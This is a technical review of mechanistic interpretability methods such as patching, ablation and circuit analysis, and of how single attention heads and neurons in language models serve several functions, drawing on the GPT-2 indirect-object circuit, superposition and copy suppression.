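# Attributing a model's behaviour to components that also serve other functions

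## Components, behaviours and the experiments that connect them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of trained neural networks through their internal parts. Researchers alter a part and infer what it contributes from the change in the output. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A component is any part that a researcher can pick out and alter, from a whole block of a layer down to an attention head, a neuron or a single weight.

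In a typical experiment, a researcher disables one attention head and measures how much the model's performance on a chosen task falls. Most readers want to know what the head does, but that is harder to infer than it looks, because the score applies to one head, on one task, under one kind of interference. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses "localization" for only the first half of the work, which is finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, without claiming what those parts compute. A component's location is its position in the network, such as "layer 9, head 6". Knowing the location isn't enough to determine the component's role, which is what it contributes to a behaviour.

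### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for how well each token in its vocabulary would continue the text. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

Between the text and the logits, each token position carries a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as an embedding of the token at that position and then passes through the model's layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, an older and simpler kind of network), and each block adds its output to the vector. The running sum is the residual stream. In a notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

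$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h} a_i^{l,h} + m_i^{l},$$

where $a_i^{l,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in that layer and $m_i^{l}$ is the output of the MLP block.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for that position and every earlier one, by multiplying the residual stream by learned matrices. A close match between the query and a position's key gives that position a large attention weight, so the head draws more information from it. The values hold the information to be moved. The head adds them up in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by another learned matrix, and writes the result into the current position's stream. An MLP block works within a single position. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and writes its own fixed vector,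 scaled by the strength of the response.

After the last layer $L$ the model multiplies the stream at the final position $n$ by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get the logits. Since the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too:

$$\text{logits} = x_n^{0} W_U + \sum_{l,h} a_n^{l,h} W_U + \sum_{l} m_n^{l} W_U .$$

An experimenter can therefore compute how much each component adds to each token's score. But the model rescales the whole stream just before it computes the scores (layer normalisation), so the equation holds only if the experimenter treats the scale as a constant.

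Addition also means that no component can send its output to just one other component. The output of a head in layer 2 stays in the sum unless something later cancels it, and every later component at that position takes the whole sum as its input. Attention heads can also carry that output to later positions. So any component can in principle affect any later one. The architecture doesn't determine which of these routes a trained model uses, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

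### Behaviours as scores

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour by input-output pairs on a specific dataset, so an explanation that fits one set of prompts may fail on another.

The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, gets such sentences right. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, the mean difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

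The same model scores lower on other measures. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also gave probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a testbed, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. That figure probably comes from a stricter test than whether "Mary" is more probable than "John", so it may not contradict the 99.3%.

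Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most as a metric. In a task where the model must choose between two names, this is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. A component that only detects that some name should come next raises both logits equally, so its effect cancels. Components add to the logits, so their contributions can be measured in the same units. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit may change the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A component whose effect is too small to change the answer doesn't show up in accuracy. The logit difference can mislead if the model already favours the wrong name, because an intervention that only damages the model will push the two logits together, which looks like a partial repair.

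### Probes, ablation and patching

Researchers can study a component without changing it by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the grammatical number of the subject, from the component's activations. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. It can also be hard to distinguish what the model has learned from what the probe has learned. Attention weights raise a similar doubt. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount how researchers at first took attention patterns as explanations, until Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different patterns could produce identical predictions. Researchers therefore have to change a component to get evidence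 that it matters to the model's behaviour.

Ablation removes a component's output. The crudest version sets the output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. This removes only what varies across those prompts. Their reference prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. A head's average output over these prompts can still indicate that a name belongs in a given position, but not which name, or that one of the names occurred twice. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output from another randomly chosen input.

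Patching is more selective. *PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of the technique for non-experts, describes it as three runs of the model on two prompts. To find where a model handles a landmark's identity, a researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, runs "The Colosseum is in" for comparison, and then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one component's output replaced by its saved Louvre value. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries something about the landmark. Components that handle what the two prompts share, such as being in English and about a place, will not show up because those properties stay constant. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but misses those that handle political leaders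 in general.

The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. Denoising copies activations from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that does not, and tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies them the other way, and tests whether the component is necessary. A component can pass one test and fail the other. For example, components A and B might both feed a third component that the behaviour depends on. If the third component fires only when both are intact, corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, but repairing only one of them restores nothing. If either A or B is enough, repairing one restores the behaviour, and corrupting only one does no visible harm.

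Ordinary patching lets the change spread to everything downstream. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, confines it to the route from one sender to chosen receivers, for instance from head 7.3 (layer 7, head 3, counting from zero) to the queries of head 9.9. The procedure needs four runs:

1. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the altered prompt and save all activations.
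3. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its altered value and every other head frozen at its original one, and save what would have reached the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, give the receiver that saved input, let everything after it recompute, and measure the score.

The third run recomputes the MLP blocks, so a "direct" path in this work may pass through an MLP, but never through another head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later extended the method to any set of paths in a network. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), such experiments take a lot of compute on large models, so researchers often use attribution patching instead, a linear estimate from gradients that needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

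### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching every component and patching only the final path answer different questions, and causal inference has names for the answers. Let $Y(u)$ be the score on prompt $u$, let $Z$ be a component's output, and let $z'$ be the value that the experimenter puts in its place. Let $M$ stand for all the other components, with $m(u)$ the values they normally take on that prompt. The notation $\text{do}(Z=z')$ means setting $Z$ by force. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give definitions that amount to

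$$\text{TE} = Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z=z')) - Y(u),$$

$$\text{DE} = Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z=z',\, M=m(u))) - Y(u).$$

For the total effect, the experimenter changes the component and lets later components react. For the direct effect, the experimenter changes it and holds the others at their normal values, so that only what the component itself writes towards the output can count. The indirect effect is what remains:

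$$\text{IE} = \text{TE} - \text{DE}.$$

In a transformer, measuring a component's direct effect takes little compute because the logits are a sum of the components' contributions. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures how far the component's output points along the direction that raises the correct token's logit. Measuring the total effect requires intervening on the component and running the model again.

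A toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows the difference between direct and indirect effects. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when information about both words is present there. Corrupting either component ruins the completion, so both have large total effects. The neuron's effect is entirely direct, but the head writes nothing that favours "Prize" by itself and affects the logit only through the neuron. An indirect effect can also have the opposite sign from the direct one, when later components offset the change.

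Vig and colleagues brought this vocabulary into language-model research, but used "indirect effect" in a different sense. They borrowed from causal mediation analysis, whose standard example is a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the illness. In their experiments, the drug corresponds to an edit of the prompt ("The nurse said that" becomes "The man said that") and the aspirin to a component. The indirect effect is the part of the edit's influence on gendered pronouns that flows through that component. In the formulas above, the intervention is on the component, and the indirect effect is what flows through the components after it.

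Defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect also guarantees that the two sum to the total. McGrath and colleagues instead define it by a separate intervention, which restores the component while giving the other components their ablated values. According to *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022), under the similar definition in Vig and colleagues, direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to sum to the total only in linear models. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the two nearly summed to the total in GPT-2.

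### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used these tools to identify a circuit, a small set of components and connections to which they attribute the John-and-Mary behaviour. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes, and implements a procedure a person could follow: note the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Path patching from each head to the logits showed that corrupting three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, sharply lowered the logit difference. At the final word, "to", these heads attend mostly to "Mary". To check that they copy whatever they attend to, the researchers simulated each head attending perfectly to a name. The name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these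 three heads name movers. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to.

Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that direct the name movers' attention to "Mary" rather than "John". These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend from "to" back to the second "John", and their output steers the name movers away from the first "John". The output carries two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position. When the researchers patched in outputs with only the name signal reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77. When they reversed only the position signal, it fell to −0.99, which means the model favoured "John".

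Tracing the values that the S-inhibition heads collect at the second "John" back one more step led to the heads that detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first. Induction heads detect the repetition less directly. Researchers already knew that these heads continue repeated text. After a sequence A B … A, they attend to B and predict it again. They depend on previous token heads, which write information at each position about the token before it.

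| Class | Heads | Acts at | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | detects the earlier "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | the same, by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
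| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | takes over copying if the name movers fail |

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They also predicted that if the model works by spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, although they concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing about the circuit.

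The analysis has considerable gaps. It does not explain the MLP blocks, yet the model fails at the task if all of those after the first layer are ablated together. A search for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently found some where the gap reached 3.09, most of the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The result also dates from 2022 and concerns a small model that was already old. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the circuit with minor differences in the larger GPT-2 Medium, but that model is also tiny by present standards. The circuit is now a textbook case. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a description of it by GPT-5, which correctly places the name movers and S-inhibition heads but credits the work to Anthropic instead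 of Redwood Research and Berkeley.

### Where location and role come apart

In the indirect object circuit, some components have more than one role, some roles belong to more than one component, and some effects have indirect causes. Without these complications, a list of important heads would nearly amount to an explanation.

A single component can have several roles. In this circuit, induction heads, which are known for copying repeated text, point to an earlier name. Merullo and colleagues compared the circuit in GPT-2 Medium with the one for a task about the colours of objects in a list, and found that 25 of 32 heads (78%) were the same. Even a single neuron may take part in unrelated computations, because superposition lets a model store more features than it has dimensions.

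Several components can also share one role. Three name mover heads do the same copying, and backup heads can take over from them. Duplicate token heads and induction heads both pass on the position of the first "John". A small drop in performance after removing one of these heads is therefore weak evidence that its role is unimportant. Kadem and Zheng cite studies in which researchers could remove most of a model's heads without catastrophic loss.

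Finally, a component's effect can appear far from the component itself. Head 3.0 acts at the second "John", in an early layer, and has no direct effect on the score of "Mary", because only components at the last position write into the stream that the model turns into the prediction. Its influence travels through the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 to the queries of the name movers, where it first becomes a preference between two names. Ranking heads by direct effect would miss head 3.0. Ablating it could show that it matters, but not whether it carried a name, a position or only the fact of a repetition, because losing any of these could lower the score for "Mary" in the same way.

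## How one component comes to serve several functions

A component can come to serve several functions in at least three ways. Training may pack unrelated functions into the same neurons, because the model has more to store than it has neurons. Different tasks may need the same operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. And some components produce information that nearly every task uses. In each case, removing the component can damage several behaviours at once, so ablation alone may not distinguish the cases. But they differ in whether a researcher could divide the component into parts with one function each.

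### Packing more features than there are neurons

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". If a layer has two neurons, its activations are points in a plane. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but any number can fit if they are allowed to overlap. Storing extra features in overlapping directions is called superposition.

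Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out the geometry in networks small enough to inspect completely. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-\tfrac12,\ 0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-\tfrac12,\ -0.87).$$

If the features are present with strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the two neurons take the values

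$$h_1 = x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3, \qquad h_2 = 0.87\,(x_2 - x_3).$$

So neuron 1 responds to all three features, and neuron 2 responds to two of them. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of $(h_1, h_2)$ with that feature's direction and then applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 1. The dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers the features perfectly despite the overlap. But if features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the network recovers each at half strength, and if all three are present equally, they cancel and it recovers nothing.

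Ablating either neuron gives a misleading picture of what it does:

| Feature present | Both neurons intact | Neuron 2 set to zero | Neuron 1 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (−1/2, 0.87) | (−1/2, 0) | (0, 0.87) |
| 3 | (−1/2, −0.87) | (−1/2, 0) | (0, −0.87) |

Zeroing neuron 2 leaves feature 1 unchanged but makes features 2 and 3 identical, so no later component can distinguish them. Zeroing neuron 1 removes feature 1 and leaves the other two readable at three quarters of their strength. A researcher who ran only the second ablation might well call neuron 1 "the feature 1 neuron", although it responds to all three features.

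Packing is useful when features are rarely active together. If each of the three features is independently present on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one, and the overlap causes errors only on those. If each is present half the time, the figure is 57%. Elhage and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. Networks without the ReLU never did this, because they had no way to filter out the interference.

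The share of a dimension that feature $i$ gets can be written as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $W_i$ is the feature's direction vector and $\hat W_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. In the triangle each feature gets $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = \tfrac23$ of a dimension, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions available. The networks also tended to overlap features that never occur together, and to put features that often occur together at right angles where they could. This may be part of why the meanings of a polysemantic neuron look so unrelated: features that rarely meet are the cheapest to combine. Elhage and colleagues themselves say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

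### Polysemantic neurons without packing

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation, but not the only one. In a layer of two neurons, for example, two features can be at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to both neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Rotating the axes separates the features perfectly.

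A neuron can also come to serve several functions by chance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random weights at the start of training can link several features to the same neuron, and noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activations, can then keep them there. According to the review, a list of unrelated things that a neuron responds to doesn't show why it responds to them all. To establish superposition, a researcher has to recover more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions.

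Some apparent polysemanticity may come from how it is measured. Standard metrics count a neuron as polysemantic if it is active for both "financial bank" and "river bank", but *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that the neuron may only be responding to the shared spelling, before the model has distinguished the two meanings. Its results attribute most of the measured polysemanticity to shared word forms and a small remainder to superposition.

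The choice of categories matters just as much. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that were most active on each class of a dataset and found that the sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Two random picks of 30% would share about 30% of their members, so the overlap is greater than chance. But a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be in both sets without being polysemantic.

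### Scale and training

*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) reports that larger models do more packing, although one might expect them to do less if packing comes from a shortage of neurons. It sampled 1,000 neurons at random from models of each size and scored how selectively each neuron responded to its best-matching feature. The average score fell clearly as the models grew.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that recur across independently trained models, which they call Rosetta neurons. They ran pairs of similarly sized language models on the same text, about 10 million tokens, and matched a neuron in one model with a neuron in the other if each was the one whose activity correlated most with the other's. The models came from four families and ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.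 The number of matches grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share of all neurons would fall to between a third and a half of its previous value.

The Rosetta neurons became more selective as models grew, while the far more numerous other neurons stayed less selective. A random sample is mostly these other neurons, so the falling average in *Learning Towards Emergence* may be compatible with a growing set of selective neurons. The two findings are based on different measures, so they are only loosely comparable.

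Dravid and colleagues attribute the split between dedicated and shared neurons to competition among features. In their mathematical model, the features that do most to reduce the training loss get their own neurons, and the rest share neurons in ways that differ from one network to the next. Larger networks also represent more features, so neurons remain in short supply as networks grow. The model assumes this shortage, so its good fit doesn't prove that the shortage exists.

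Even among very small models, the neurons that serve a function can change with model size. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) studied neurons associated with semantic roles, such as the agent who performs an action, in four models with 0.4 to 57 million transformer parameters. Ablating the agent neurons hurt performance in the smaller models and improved it in the larger ones. Neurons for different roles interfered with each other only in the larger models. Even the largest of the four is smaller than GPT-2 Small, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that a neuron's label at one model size holds at another.

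Less is known about when during training the sharing appears. Dravid and colleagues found almost no Rosetta neurons in untrained networks, so training must produce them, but that comparison doesn't show when. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, each feature's share of a dimension jumped between fixed values during training, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. One network first compressed its features linearly and only later rearranged them into a better, non-linear packing.

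### One operation in several tasks

A component can also have several uses without storing several things. For example, Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium uses some of the same heads for both the John-and-Mary task and the coloured-objects task. In the second task, the prompt lists objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. A worked example comes first to show that the answer should be a colour.

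Both tasks require the model to pick one word from several candidates earlier in the text and copy it. In both, duplicate token heads and induction heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads (the name movers of the earlier circuit) copy the answer. However, a repeated "John" marks the name to avoid, while a repeated "pencil" marks the object whose colour the model should copy. The seven heads that the tasks did not share reflect this difference. Three inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from a word, and one negative mover head mattered only in the name task. Three content gatherer heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the question and pass on which object it asks about, mattered only in the colour task.

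To check that role, the researchers blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what the model would get by picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

Before any intervention, the model always answered with one of the three colours on the list, but it was right only half the time. The inhibition heads were active on this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Forcing the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, half to each, raised accuracy to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Adjusting the inhibition heads alone gave 81.5%, and adjusting the negative mover head alone gave 78.1%.

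These accuracy figures are weaker evidence of reuse than they look. The researchers knew the answers and directed the heads' attention to the wrong colours, and the negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The mover heads provide stronger evidence because the researchers did not adjust them. After the change to the inhibition heads, the mover heads' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This is exactly the chain of effects expected from the John-and-Mary circuit, even though the colour task has different content and a different sentence structure.

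The circuits for two further tasks overlap less with those for the names and colours tasks. When the model has to complete "The capital of France is", it uses four of the same mover heads, out of seven, but only four of the sixteen components in the whole circuit are shared. When it has to choose an end year later than a given start year, it relies mostly on MLP blocks. Of the 18 components in that circuit, four also belong to the colours circuit and three to the names circuit. Merullo and colleagues warn that such percentages depend on the threshold for including a component in a circuit. The 78% overlap between names and colours was calculated using the top 2% of heads at each stage of the patching.

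The overlap also shrinks in larger versions of GPT-2. The names and colours tasks shared five of their ten heads with the largest direct effect in GPT-2 Large, and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the ten names heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads on the colours task, and a fifth acted as a negative mover. GPT-2 XL used the same operation for both tasks, but it had more heads that could perform it, and different heads had the largest direct effect on each task.

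Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, found a similar pattern in Vicuna-33B, a much larger model with 60 layers. Their tasks give a few facts, such as that John has an apple and Mary has a dog, and ask the model either to judge a conclusion or to complete one ("So Mary has a kind of…"). Heads that signal whether a statement is true are central to the judging tasks, and heads of the same class help with completion by responding to the worked example in the prompt. But different heads supply the final word in affirmative and negative sentences. The affirmative sentence requires going from "dog" to "animal", while the negative one uses a different relation. Here too, whether tasks share heads depends more on the operation than on the subject matter.

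### Shared infrastructure

A model has to build a usable representation of a word before it can do anything with it. In the capitals task, Merullo and colleagues traced the information that mover heads collect at "France" back to a series of early MLP blocks, especially the first. These blocks add information to the vector at the country's position, and later heads extract the capital from it.

Altering the first MLP block at "France" should therefore change the answer, even if the block does nothing specific to capitals. It would presumably also affect questions about French food or the French president. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from one task with 47 countries, and nobody in that work tested whether the same block prepares the same words for other tasks. But the idea explains how a component can matter to many behaviours without deciding the outcome of any of them.

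Circuit diagrams can easily omit such components. The path patching in the John-and-Mary work in effect treated the MLP blocks as part of the connections between heads, and the resulting circuit contains only attention heads.

### Several behaviours in one attention head

These routes can be hard to tell apart in a single head. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* traced how a small model without MLP blocks predicts repeated argument names in the documentation of Python functions. Within the same prompt, head 1.4 attended to the token just before or a few tokens back in some places and acted as an induction head in others.

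Janiak, Mathwin and Heimersheim followed this up in 2023 by examining the head across the model's ordinary training text. They collected about 5 million attention patterns from 5,000 prompts and assigned a pattern to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it. The most common behaviour was attention to recent tokens, followed by inactivity, in which the head attends only to markers at the edges of the text. Many patterns fitted no category, including regular attention from one indented new line of code to another with a deeper indent.

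The researchers then built prompts that called for one behaviour each. At the position where the behaviour occurred, they redirected all of the head's attention to the marker at the start of the text, and measured how often the model's top prediction was still correct:

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct, head intact | Correct, attention redirected | Mean probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
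| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a bigger indent | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Redirecting the head's attention at other positions made little difference, so each behaviour mattered where it occurred. Attention to recent tokens seems to be a supporting operation, since induction heads depend on it. The other two behaviours seem to be separate functions that share one head, and the researchers suspected that this helps the model by saving parameters. They did not work out how the head switches between functions.

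Similar heads exist in deployed models. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined one in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that it helps compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad sample of text, it also linked the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret", and the two tokens that make up a year, attending from "776" back to "1". The researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most, and the three behaviours fell into separate clusters. By one estimate, at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles.

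A neuron always writes the same vector at varying strength, so if it has several meanings, later components need other neurons to determine which one applies. An attention head can write different behaviours in different directions, which later components can distinguish from that head's output alone. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic with or without superposition, but they have not determined which is true of theirs.

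*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* supports this with transformers trained on artificial sequences, where the correct computation is known in advance. Each sequence depended on several independent hidden factors, which the models represented in orthogonal directions. Single heads could still contribute to several factors at once, because correct prediction constrains only the sum of the heads' outputs. The division of work among heads depended on the number of heads and the course of training, among other things. Separate representations of two factors in the residual stream therefore don't guarantee that separate heads handle them.

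### What each route predicts

If a component has several functions because training packed them together, a researcher should be able to separate them by describing the activations along other directions. In the triangle example, the neurons' own axes mix the features, but measuring along $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ and discarding negative values isolates each feature when it occurs alone. Removing only the positive part of the activation along $w_2$ would then remove feature 2 and spare feature 1 or feature 3 when either occurs alone. An ordinary change of coordinates is enough for features that are merely rotated, but it gives only two directions in a plane, so separating three features requires a method that allows more directions than dimensions.

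When a component reuses one operation for several functions, it should not be possible to separate those functions within it. A researcher can sort a mover head's inputs into names and colours, but the same weights copy both, so a change that stops the head copying names should also disturb its copying of colours. Shared infrastructure should be partly separable. A researcher should be able to separate what an early block writes about France from what it writes about Germany, but not its contribution to questions about capitals from its contribution to questions about food.

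Luger and colleagues compared two heads in Claude Haiku 3.5: the line-width head and a head known for picking out the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. The answer head also seemed to find relevant content in other settings, such as dialogue. They passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. These features also marked relevant content in a range of contexts, and they had been nearly at right angles to one another before the head brought them together. When the researchers did the same with a feature for years in the line-width head, the nearby features were all about years. Their best guess is that the answer head performs one general operation and that a good decomposition would leave it whole, while the line-width head would split into three. The direct test would be to find weights for three separate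 heads, one for each behaviour, that together reproduce the line-width head's output. As of May 2026, they still listed this test as work they hoped to see.

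## Whether several uses amount to one general function

A component may seem to have several functions only because researchers studied it in several tasks and described it separately in each. Luger and colleagues suspect this is true of the answer head in Claude Haiku 3.5, but they could not state its general operation precisely. Researchers were able to do so for head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small.

### One operation behind two labels

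Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers in the John-and-Mary circuit, where it lowers the score of "Mary", the right answer. When a random series of tokens repeats, it lowers the score of the token that an induction head would raise, as an "anti-induction head" does. Neither label explains why training would produce a head that lowers the score of the right answer.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, proposed a single operation that accounts for both labels. It has three steps:

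1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", so "war" becomes more probable.

In the John-and-Mary task, the name movers copy "Mary", so the head suppresses it. On repeated random tokens, induction heads do the copying. The head looks harmful in both tasks because copying gives the right answer. In ordinary text, copying is often a mistake. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", suppressing a second "Adobe" leaves more probability for "passwords".

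The researchers checked steps 2 and 3 in the head's weights. For step 3, they computed what the head would write if it attended to only one token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". For step 2, they built a query from the direction that represents a prediction of one token and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The best match was the predicted token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. The match was much weaker when the query represented the token itself instead of a prediction of it, so the head doesn't simply look for repeated words.

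The weights show what the head would do in an idealised setting, but not how much of its effect on real text comes from copy suppression. To measure that, McDougall and colleagues used an unusual ablation on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. From the vectors that the head collects from earlier tokens, the ablation removed everything that copy suppression doesn't need:

- It kept only the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model, at that point, most strongly predicted would come next. It replaced the others with average values.
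- From each vector it kept only the part that lowers the score of the token the vector came from.

They then compared the model's predictions before and after, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0 when the two are identical. Let $\overline D_{\text{kept}}$ be the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and $\overline D_{\text{none}}$ the average when mean ablation removes the head's whole direct effect. The share of the effect that copy suppression explains is

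$$1 - \frac{\overline D_{\text{kept}}}{\overline D_{\text{none}}}.$$

Restricting both which tokens the head could draw on and what it could write preserved 76.9% of its effect. Restricting only the tokens preserved 95.2%, and restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1%. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect.

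The figure of 76.9% depends on the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next token, but only 45% if increases and decreases in the loss don't cancel out. The head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, and the description covers the harmful cases less well. The test is also easy to score well on, since many other heads in the last three layers score above 50%, although head 10.7 scores highest. When the researchers recomputed the head's attention using only the predictions already in the residual stream, the simplest version explained 25%, and a version with several changes, including an allowance for related words, explained 61%. Something else in the residual stream also guides the head's attention, and the researchers don't know what it represents.

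The researchers also revised the description to account for related words. In 42% of cases where the head attended to a token in real text, that token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The head seems to suppress a word along with its variants.

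Even with these gaps, copy suppression is a substantive claim about the head. It specifies when the head should act (when the model predicts a token that is already in the text) and what the head should do (lower that token's score). The description would have been wrong if the head had often suppressed tokens the model wasn't predicting, or raised the scores of the tokens it attended to.

### Succession and three other uses

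In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". The same heads handle numbers, months and days, so the general description "succession" replaces several narrow ones.

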